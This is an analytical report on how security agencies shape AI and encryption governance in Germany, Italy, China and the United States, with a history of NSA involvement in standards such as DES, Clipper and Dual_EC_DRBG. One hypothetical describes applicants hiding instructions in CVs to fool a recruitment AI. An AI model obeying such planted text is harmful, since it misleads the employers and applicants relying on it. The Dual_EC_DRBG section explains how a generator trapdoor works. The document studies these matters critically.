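*Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (why.berlin, 2026) reports that the digital and interior ministries then set up the institute together. For now it is what Pralle and colleagues call a virtual institution, with a "nucleus" drawn from two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the cyber agency, covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August. It is based in Berlin and has no regulatory powers. On the scale, the BSI is a tester and, together with BNetzA, something like a temporary parent.

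The nucleus's replacement is undecided. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company wholly owned by the federal government, partly because it could pay more than a normal public body. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the managing director and could issue instructions. Proposed budgets range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Pralle and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate to share secrets with an institute inside two agencies that have their own enforcement powers.

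Those powers grew in the same summer. Germany's law for carrying out the EU AI Act took effect on 29 July and made BNetzA the main market surveillance authority (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). A market surveillance authority checks products on sale and can order changes or a withdrawal. The law also gives the BSI three smaller jobs, at least until the government names the authority that will enforce a separate EU law on the security of digital products (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026).

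Suppose the BSI suspects that applicants can fool a recruitment program by hiding instructions in their CVs. The program counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act, which sets security requirements for such systems. The BSI must tell BNetzA, which then has to consider whether to act. BNetzA makes the decision and informs the BSI of the result.

The BSI has more influence over the tests, because it and BNetzA jointly write the rules for checking the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. The BSI's statement to a Bundestag committee, *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), describes these rules as binding. The BSI therefore helps set thresholds, but only for cybersecurity. Its third job is to decide which organisations may certify biometric systems, such as face recognition, while the national accreditation body assesses and monitors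 those organisations. The BSI could reject a certifier, but this does not let it ban a product.

The law creates a separate chamber inside BNetzA for the most sensitive uses, including AI for policing, border control and the courts. Its three members are BNetzA's president and vice-presidents, who may not take instructions from anyone and must report to the Bundestag every year. The BSI has no seat on the chamber. Its work falls under the interior ministry, which is also responsible for the federal police, so the chamber prevents that ministry from making decisions about police AI.

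### Italy

Italy has given a security agency more legal power over civilian AI than any of the other four countries has. Law 132 of September 2025 names two national authorities. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI and approves the bodies that certify it. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the market and can carry out inspections and impose penalties. The government wanted this division from the start. *L'applicazione dell'AI Act in Italia e la tutela del consumatore* (2025) finds it in the original version of the bill.

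The details depend on further decrees. The cabinet gave two of them preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. In *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti*, the journalist Federica Meta (2026) described a system centred on AgID and ACN. The draft decree on supervision would give the two agencies the AI Act's full powers of inspection and sanction, but would leave financial firms to the financial regulators.

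On the scale, ACN holds a veto, but only after a product goes on sale. If a company sold an unsafe recruitment program in Italy, ACN could demand its documents, order it to fix the program and, if it refused, have the program withdrawn. ACN could not tell Anthropic or Google to hold back a new general-purpose model, because under the AI Act the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of those models. ACN therefore has more legal power than the NSA over finished applications, but a weaker role in judging frontier models before release.

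ACN has close ties to Italy's intelligence system, though it is not an intelligence service itself. The government created it in 2021 and gave it cybersecurity work that had belonged to the department coordinating the country's two spy agencies. Its first director general, Roberto Baldoni, had been a deputy head of that department. The intelligence services also have representatives in the ACN unit that prepares for cyber crises.

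ACN is also linked to the intelligence services through political oversight. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss ACN's director general, and may delegate supervision of ACN to the same official who oversees the intelligence services. That official, Alfredo Mantovano, an undersecretary in the prime minister's office, also announced the AI decrees in June. Parliament's intelligence committee, COPASIR, can summon ACN's head and receives an annual report on part of the agency's work.

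Critics in Italy object that ACN cannot be a neutral supervisor because it is under the prime minister. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The government buys and uses AI itself, so ACN may have to investigate a ministry whose leader sits in cabinet with the prime minister, who can dismiss ACN's director. In March 2024 the data protection authority proposed itself for the role instead, telling parliament and the government that it already had the necessary independence and skills.

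The government can reasonably reply that Article 70 concerns how an authority uses its powers, and does not plainly require a body as detached from ministers as a data protection authority. Germany's BNetzA also falls within a ministry's remit. But the Act sets a higher standard for AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, where the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. Germany built its chamber to satisfy this rule. Italy's draft decree assigns supervision in these areas to the data protection authority, whose opinion of 29 July, Garante Privacy (2026), records the role.

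The draft removes the most serious part of the objection. ACN would still supervise AI in recruitment and education, where it has to judge discrimination as well as security. As a cyber agency, it will have to hire or borrow people who understand bias in shortlisting job applicants. There is no public evidence that the intelligence services have steered its decisions on AI, but it has not supervised AI for long enough to have made many.

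### What the EU's national security exemption covers

ACN can run some AI systems outside the rules that it enforces against others. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever organisation uses them. Italy's Law 132 has a matching exclusion, which names the intelligence services and ACN's own work to protect national security in cyberspace.

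Whether the Act applies depends on the system's purpose. If an intelligence service uses a program to identify suspected foreign agents, the Act does not cover it. If the service lends the same program to the police to look for burglars, the Act applies, because fighting burglary is law enforcement. A company can't claim the exemption for a product it sells to banks just because an intelligence service also bought it.

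The Act lets each government choose which authorities supervise civilian systems, including the banks' copy, and does not bar security agencies. When ACN inspects a recruitment program, the Act applies in full because the program has a civilian purpose, so ACN is bound by the duty of impartiality in Article 70. The authorities' staff must collectively understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety, and a cyber agency starts with expertise in perhaps two of these areas.

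Article 2(3) also protects member states' "competences" in national security, and a government might argue that supervising dangerous models is one of them. Pralle and colleagues use a modest version of this argument to justify DE-AISI. They note that the Act's rules on the most powerful models concern harm to the EU market as a whole, while a single country may want to know how exposed its own power stations are. DE-AISI needs no exemption from the Act to assess this, because it only tests models that companies choose to share.

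Orders to companies would be harder to defend. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a British law that made telecom companies pass customers' data to the security agencies. The court accepted that EU law does not cover a state's own secret activities, but held that it does cover duties placed on private companies, even for national security. The case concerned a privacy directive, and the AI Act has broader wording, so the court might decide differently. Still, a government that used "national security" to take over the supervision of ordinary commercial AI would face a serious legal challenge.

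Secrecy also limits what civilian supervisors can see. Under the German law, BNetzA generally may not collect data from public bodies if this would expose a confidential source or classified material. It may do so in individual cases if its work requires the data and it takes special precautions. This exception gives BNetzA a limited way to investigate a public body that it suspects of using classification to hide an unlawful system.

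### China

China has no comparable boundary between civilian regulation and state security. Seven bodies issued its rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Wang Xiaohong, the Minister of Public Security, is among the signatories of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). His ministry runs the police and has a large role in domestic political security. The other six bodies were the CAC, which regulates the internet, and the authorities for economic planning, education, science, industry and broadcasting. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, did not sign.

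China Law Translate's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* covers AI services for the public in mainland China and lists protecting national security among its aims. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)* treats this as a pivotal step in bringing a product to market. Earlier rules that the CAC and the police ministry issued together in 2018 require such providers to send their assessment to both authorities.

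The police ministry jointly wrote the rules, and the police can inspect a chatbot provider, demand corrections and penalise it. But in practice the CAC can block a new chatbot from launching. A company has to register a public chatbot with the CAC, whose local office first tests it, largely for politically forbidden answers. This division of power offers less protection than it would elsewhere, since the CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping leads.

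The Ministry of State Security's formal role is in a different procedure, the cybersecurity review. Rules in force since 2022 list it among 13 member bodies, alongside the police ministry and the state secrecy and cryptography administrations. The review covers technology that operators of critical infrastructure want to buy, and data handling by online platforms that may affect national security. The review could cover an AI product if, say, a power company wanted to install it.

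A single member can delay a purchase for months but can't block it alone. The CAC's review office drafts a conclusion and sends it to the members, who have 15 working days to reply. If they all agree, the review ends. If one objects, such as the Ministry of State Security, the case moves to a special procedure that normally takes up to 90 more working days but can take longer, and the Party commission has to approve the result. In 2023, after a review, the CAC told infrastructure operators to stop buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The government did not publish the members' views, so outsiders can't tell which ministry pressed for the ban.

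### The six countries compared

The numbers in the table refer to the five roles: adviser (1), tester (2), threshold setter (3), veto holder (4) and parent body (5).

| Country | Security body and role | Who appoints its head | Who decides | Power over companies | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA: tester and threshold-setter (2, 3) | President, with Senate approval | NSA director on covered models; White House and Commerce on restrictions | None of its own over releases | Congress's intelligence committees; inspector general |
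| Britain | NCSC, part of GCHQ: adviser, some testing (1, 2) | Foreign secretary, for GCHQ | Technology ministers | None | Intelligence and Security Committee |
| France | SGDSN: joint parent of INESIA (5); ANSSI: adviser and tester (1, 2) | President, for the SGDSN | SGDSN and enterprise directorate on INESIA's work; civilian regulators on enforcement | None through INESIA | Prime minister; parliament |
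| Germany | BSI: tester, joint host of DE-AISI, joint author of cybersecurity test rules (2, 3, 5) | Federal government | BNetzA on most AI products | Approves certifiers of biometric AI | Interior ministry; Bundestag |
| Italy | ACN: market supervisor (4) | Prime minister | ACN, outside finance and the data protection authority's field | Inspection, fines and withdrawal, under the draft decree | Prime minister; COPASIR |
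| China | Police ministry: joint author of rules (3); Ministry of State Security: seat in cybersecurity review | Party leadership; legislature formally | CAC on chatbots; Party commission on disputed reviews | Police can inspect and penalise; either ministry can delay a review | Party leadership |

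## What did the NSA's seat in encryption standards do to those standards?

The NSA has helped write America's civilian encryption standards since the 1970s, and declassified files, lawsuits and leaks have revealed much of what it did. An encryption standard specifies how to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American standards bind only federal agencies, but banks, phone makers and foreign companies adopt them too. A weakness in one standard can therefore expose a large part of the world's traffic, including traffic the NSA is supposed to protect and traffic it wants to read.

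### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) invited the public to submit a cipher for unclassified government data. IBM offered a descendant of its earlier cipher Lucifer, whose best-known version had a 128-bit key. The bureau had few cryptographers, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design. By the time the bureau published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977, the key was 56 bits long and the cipher's substitution tables had changed.

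Thomas Johnson wrote in an internal NSA history, later declassified, that the agency had tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48 and had settled for 56. The Senate Intelligence Committee reached a milder conclusion in 1978, finding that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but that IBM had made the decisions and the NSA had not tampered with the design.

The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, and so doubles the time or the number of chips an attacker needs. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion DES keys a second. At that speed, the key lengths discussed in the 1970s compare as follows.

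| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (the NSA's preference) | 281 trillion | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits (Lucifer) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The machine found its first key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. Eight more bits in the key would have made the search 256 times longer.

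Outsiders saw the problem before the standard took effect. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, calculated in 1977 that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every possible key in 20 hours. They put its cost at about $20 million, which an intelligence service could afford but a criminal could not. The bureau thought such a machine would be much harder to build. The obvious explanation for the NSA's preference is that it wanted a cipher that only a rich government could break.

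At the time, the substitution tables aroused more suspicion than the key did. DES repeatedly splits data into six-bit pieces and uses one of eight tables to replace each piece with four bits. Alan Konheim, who worked on the cipher at IBM, recalled sending the tables to Washington and getting different ones back. But his colleague Walter Tuchman insisted that the NSA had not dictated "a single wire". Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain the rules used to design the tables, and critics wondered whether the tables hid a trapdoor.

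The DES tables turned out to contain a hidden defence against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published in 1990. In this attack, the codebreaker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. If the tables make some of these differences much more common than others, the codebreaker can work out parts of the key. The attack needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break DES, which made it impractical. When Biham and Shamir replaced the tables with random ones, the cipher became far weaker.

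Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that the IBM team had known of the attack by 1974 and had built the tables to resist it. After talking to the NSA, the company kept the design rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Johnson's history also credits the NSA with strengthening the tables. It remains unclear how much of the work was IBM's and how much was the NSA's. The tables made DES stronger, but the shorter key weakened it, and that mattered more because trying keys was always the most practical way to break DES.

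The secrecy also did harm, because for 16 years designers outside the two organisations built ciphers without knowing about the attack. Some of these ciphers, including Japan's FEAL, were quickly broken with it once Biham and Shamir had published.

### The 1987 Act and the 1989 memorandum

In 1984, President Reagan signed a directive that extended the NSA's role to unclassified but "sensitive" information, including data in civilian agencies. Congress then tried to settle who should write civilian standards with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave the job for unclassified federal systems to the National Bureau of Standards. Under the act, the bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate", which means Congress wanted the NSA to be an adviser on the five-role scale.

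In March 1989, NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, and the NSA's director, William Studeman, signed a memorandum that gave the NSA something closer to a veto. It set up a technical working group, with three members from each agency, that had to review new security techniques for consistency with national security before NIST made them public.

If NIST's staff proposed a cipher that the NSA disliked, neither agency could outvote the other, because each had three members. Either could refer the dispute to the secretaries of commerce and defence, and from there it could reach the president. Under the memorandum, nobody could act on the proposal until the dispute was resolved. Equal membership therefore favoured the NSA. NIST needed agreement to produce a standard, but the NSA could do without a strong civilian cipher and could get what it wanted by letting the dispute drag on.

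Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, told a House committee in May 1989 that the issue was how far the memorandum subverted the responsibilities the Act had given to NIST. NIST and the NSA later wrote to Congress that NIST was still in charge of its own standards. But in 1993 the GAO reported that NIST followed the NSA's lead on certain cryptographic standards, and a year later Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA much more authority than the Act had.

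The NSA designed the algorithm that NIST proposed for its digital signature standard in August 1991. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST's staff had been interested in RSA, a method already popular with industry, which can also encrypt messages. In an internal memo of January 1990, they complained that it was difficult, "if not impossible", to reconcile what the NSA, NIST and the public wanted. After long discussions in the working group, NIST proposed an algorithm that could only sign. The NSA's role in designing it emerged partly through a lawsuit by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group. NIST doubled the maximum key length from 512 to 1,024 bits after outside cryptographers objected.

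The NSA also used its position to repair a standard. In 1993 NIST published SHA, an NSA design that computes a short fingerprint of a file. The NSA soon found a flaw, which it did not describe, and in 1995 NIST issued a version with one small extra operation. Three years later two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, found an attack that worked on the original but not on the corrected version.

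### The Clipper chip

The Clinton White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. The chip used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, so it was much stronger than DES against anyone without the government's help.

At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". This contained the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum and the key for that call, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. The government kept a copy of every chip's unique key, with half held by NIST and half by the Treasury. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves, decrypt the call's key and listen. The receiving chip worked only if the checksum was correct, so that people couldn't leave the field out.

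Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, so on average one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could feed random fields to their own chip until it accepted one, then send that field with a real message. The other person's chip would decrypt the message normally, but the police would get nothing useful from the field. Finding a field that passed took about 42 minutes on Blaze's test hardware, which was too slow for most phone calls but tolerable for files and email. The NSA replied that people had simpler ways to avoid a wiretap, which was true and was also one of the critics' main arguments against the whole scheme.

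NIST adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, after receiving 320 public comments, two of them favourable. Few people bought the phones. The NSA was not solely responsible, since the White House decided to promote the chip, with strong support from the FBI. But the plan made NIST, a civilian standards body, a holder of keys for wiretaps, which gave companies reason to doubt whose interests it served.

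NIST recovered some of that trust when it replaced DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor. They submitted 15 acceptable designs and spent three years attacking one another's work in public. The winner, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. The NSA studied the finalists and gave NIST figures on their hardware performance, but NIST made the choice. In 2003 the NSA approved the cipher for top secret information. This is the best evidence that the NSA's expertise can help a civilian standard without giving the agency control of it.

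### Dual_EC_DRBG

The worst case came in 2006, when NIST published four methods for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys, including an NSA design called Dual_EC_DRBG. If an eavesdropper can predict those numbers, the strength of the cipher no longer matters.

The design uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of coordinates that satisfy a particular equation. Mathematicians can add two such points, and so can multiply a point by a whole number through repeated addition. A computer can do this quickly even when the number is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the starting point and the result.

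The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*, for everyone to use. The generator then works like this:

1. It starts with a secret number, *s*.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s* and takes the first coordinate of the result as its new secret number, *t*.
3. It multiplies *Q* by *t*, takes the first coordinate, drops 16 bits and publishes the rest as its random output.
4. For the next output, it multiplies *P* by *t* to get another secret number, *u*, and carries on in the same way.

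Someone who sees only the output can't recover *t* or predict *u*. But suppose that whoever chose the two points picked *Q* and a number *d*, then calculated *P* = *d* × *Q*. Anyone who holds *d* can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to get a short list of candidates for the point *t* × *Q*. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d* × *t* × *Q*, which equals *t* × *P*. The first coordinate of that point is *u*, the generator's next secret number. The holder can use it to calculate the next output, check this against the real one to eliminate wrong guesses, and then predict every number that follows.

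This could be enough to read a private connection on the internet. When a browser contacts a bank, the two computers openly exchange some random numbers before they agree on a secret key. If one of them uses Dual_EC_DRBG to generate both those numbers and the secret ones used to make the key, the open numbers can reveal the secret ones.

A designer can easily rule out such a trapdoor by running a public phrase through a scrambling function and using the result to make the point, so that nobody could have chosen *d* first. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* had come from. Don Johnson, a contractor working on the standard, replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He added that *Q* could have been generated openly, but the "NSA kyboshed this idea". NIST published the standard despite this exchange.

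In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible trapdoor at a cryptography conference. They said they were not accusing anyone of planting it. The generator was also much slower than its alternatives, and other researchers had shown that its output was slightly biased, so there was little ordinary reason to use it. NIST kept it for another six years. An appendix let users make their own points, but products seeking government certification had to use the official ones.

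In September 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The documents described a programme costing about $250 million a year that worked with companies to make their products easier to exploit. One of its aims was to influence "policies, standards and specification" for commercial encryption. According to the *Times*, internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found in 2007. That December, Reuters reported that RSA, a security company, had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used toolkit under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

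Within days of the September reports, NIST told people to stop using the generator. It removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft guidance in April 2014 and published the final version without it in June 2015. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 warning was "regrettable". The NSA has never admitted to knowing *d*, and outsiders can't prove that it does. Still, the agency chose the points, discouraged the method that would have cleared it of suspicion, and paid to spread a slow generator, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that covers all three.

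The episode also harmed people the NSA was supposed to protect. Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls, with its own value for *Q*. In 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. Researchers compared versions and discovered that someone had replaced *Q* in 2012, presumably with a point whose secret number the intruder knew. The generator's design already allowed for a trapdoor, so the intruder did not have to invent one.

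### NIST's reforms and the cost in trust

In 2014, NIST's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, examined what had gone wrong, with help from seven experts including Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. They found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. NIST staff had known about the possible trapdoor and had accepted the NSA's assurances. The committee said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted", which meant hiring more cryptographers of its own. It did not ask NIST to stop consulting the NSA.

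In 2016, NIST set out new procedures, promising to develop standards in the open, explain its decisions, use public competitions for important ciphers and disclose the NSA's contributions. Federal law still requires it to consult the NSA. The largest test of the new approach was post-quantum cryptography, meaning ciphers that should resist quantum computers. NIST received 82 submissions from around the world and published its first three standards in August 2024. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had worked on several submissions, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA.

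The dispute over two other ciphers, Simon and Speck, shows how much trust the NSA had lost. The agency published the ciphers, which are compact enough for cheap sensors and tags, in June 2013, the month of the first Snowden leaks, and then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. Delegates from several American allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted and complained that the NSA had not fully explained its design choices. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters in 2017, "I don't trust the designers." The NSA withdrew the weakest versions, but ISO's cryptography experts still rejected the rest in 2018.

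Nobody had found a practical attack on the full ciphers. The delegates were judging the NSA as well as its ciphers, which was reasonable after Dual_EC_DRBG, since reviewers would not find a good trapdoor. Another part of ISO did adopt both ciphers for radio tags later that year. But the NSA may well have offered two sound ciphers and failed to get them into the general standard because of what it had done with Dual_EC_DRBG.

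### Reviewing research before publication

The NSA has also tried to influence the research that standards depend on. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned the main professional body for electrical engineers that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms-export rules. Investigators later accepted that Meyer had acted alone. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew the order after protests.

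Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, preferred a negotiated arrangement. A study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended one in February 1981. Researchers would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency could ask for changes or delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from the National Academy of Sciences' nominees. Nobody had to take part, and authors could ignore the committee's conclusion. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because even voluntary review might discourage good work.

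The NSA raised few objections, and academic cryptography grew quickly in the following decade. But professors could ignore the scheme more easily than companies could. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, describing two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a reviewer had already passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

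AI has revived the issue. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the dispute to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

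The Information, a technology news site, reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work that might lead to breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. On 6 December Reuters named Google as well. Its two anonymous sources, quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's research had almost stopped in November.

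The same sources described rules that the NSA had drafted and shown to the companies. People doing sensitive cryptography with AI would need a government security clearance. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in ciphers, and the NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

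The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions before that story ran. On 8 December it said in a statement that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the agency as saying that it was working with the companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services while "advancing research that improves national security". In The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), Reuters took the statement as a reply to its own and others' reporting. DiMolfetta noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The NSA could truthfully deny slowing down technology in general even if it had asked three companies to stop work on one subject.

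It is also uncertain how far the NSA was responsible for the pause. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration as a whole and says it is unclear whether every company complied. OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. In mid-November its head of research, Mark Chen, asked staff not to set OpenAI's models to work on problems that could break encryption, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet", according to The Information, as relayed by Faisal. Anthropic published four theoretical papers on 30 November about attacking the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, so the pause evidently did not cover all its earlier work.

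The danger justifies some secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods. Replacing ciphers takes years, and a published method would help attackers in the meantime. The NSA warned in an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

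The advisory is evidence that the NSA was doing its defensive job. On 2 December it told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum ciphers immediately, and it joined the White House's cyber office and CISA in giving everyone else the same advice. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. An agency that cared only about reading other people's messages would have kept quiet, as the NSA did about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. But outsiders don't know what the companies found, so they can't check whether the NSA has held back anything useful to its codebreakers. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, on the old problem of the dual mission: "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots."

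The reported proposals would go much further than the 1981 scheme. That scheme applied to finished papers, whereas the pause stops researchers from looking for results. Authors knew the scheme's terms and could appeal to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were in the minority. In 2026 the companies learned the terms privately from an agency that also decides whether their models count as covered frontier models, and they had no known route of appeal. A clearance rule would shut out many of the companies' foreign staff. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

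Such limits may also fail to achieve their purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the lead it was meant to protect. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 16 years, when very few people could have discovered it. In 2026 two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months, and other laboratories are likely to follow.

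## What did security vetoes over telecom networks do?

Security agencies have had more direct power over telecoms than the NSA had over encryption, which it influenced through a civilian standards body. Telecom operators usually need a licence, and whoever grants it can refuse, attach conditions or forbid a supplier's equipment. In New Zealand, the signals intelligence agency can itself halt an operator's plans. American and Swedish regulators made the decisions but relied on security bodies for the reasons. In Britain, an intelligence agency supervised tests of the equipment, and ministers decided how to respond to the results. Most of the disputes concerned Chinese companies, above all Huawei, a large maker of network equipment.

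### Team Telecom in the United States

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses companies to carry calls and data between the United States and other countries. When an applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC asks the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments whether the licence would endanger national security or law enforcement. The officials who answer, including FBI lawyers, are known as Team Telecom. They worked informally for more than 20 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States*. The law firm Locke Lord (2020) says they had no official rules, timelines or public leadership.

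Formally, Team Telecom could only advise the FCC, but the FCC normally waited for its advice, so the team could hold up a licence by not answering. China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned company, applied in September 2011, and the departments took until July 2018 to recommend a refusal, on the grounds that Beijing could exploit and control the company. The FCC agreed and refused the licence in 2019, as a federal appeals court recounted in a later case (D.C. Circuit, 2023). Michael O'Rielly, an FCC commissioner, complained to Congress in 2018 that the team's repeated requests for information delayed applications "substantially" (quoted in the law firm Wiley's *President Creates Regime for Federal Review of Foreign Telecom Transactions*).

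In April 2020, Executive Order 13913 turned Team Telecom into a formal committee chaired by the Attorney General. The committee has 120 days for a first review and another 90 if it finds a risk, though the Department of Justice notes that complex cases can take longer. The 120 days begin only when the applicant has answered all the committee's questions, as Morrison Foerster (2020) pointed out. HWG (2020), another law firm, thought such loopholes could weaken the deadlines. It expected majority voting to prevent stalemates but also to produce more recommendations to block or revoke licences, and it complained that the order sidelined the economic agencies. The Director of National Intelligence writes a threat assessment for each application but has no vote. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has a vote.

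The FCC's policy is to decide for itself but to defer to the departments' expertise on national security. In April 2020, for example, Team Telecom unanimously recommended revoking the licences of China Telecom's American subsidiary, partly because the company had broken an earlier security agreement. The FCC revoked them in October 2021, after the company had responded in writing to the public evidence. The departments had also submitted classified evidence they had gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The FCC (2021) wrote that this evidence supported its findings but was not necessary to them.

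This made the decision much easier for a court to review. China Telecom called the FCC's fears speculative, but in December 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation without considering the classified evidence. The judges dismissed the company's separate case to see that evidence as moot, according to JURIST's *US appeals court rejects China state-owned company’s challenge to FCC revocation* (2022), so they never had to decide whether a company can lose its licence because of evidence it hasn't seen. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the revocation of another Chinese carrier's licences, ruling that the power to issue licences implies a power to revoke them.

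The FCC followed the departments' advice against both China Mobile and China Telecom, so that advice worked much like a veto. But the FCC had to publish reasons that could stand up in court without the secret evidence.

### Global Crossing's surveillance conditions

Team Telecom has usually asked for conditions rather than a refusal. Its best-known agreement dates from September 2003, when Global Crossing was selling a controlling stake to ST Telemedia of Singapore. Global Crossing's fibre-optic network connected 27 countries. Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong had already dropped out of the purchase because of American security objections.

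*Strict rules help U.S. access data traffic on undersea cables* (2013), a *Washington Post* investigation published in The Japan Times, reported that the government required Global Crossing to maintain an internal cell of American citizens with government clearances. Their jobs included fulfilling surveillance requests quickly and confidentially. The company also had to run an operations centre on American soil that officials could visit at 30 minutes' notice (Boing Boing, 2013). It could not share some of the information with its own directors, according to The Global Legal Post's *'Team Telecom' gets access to secret data in IT companies*.

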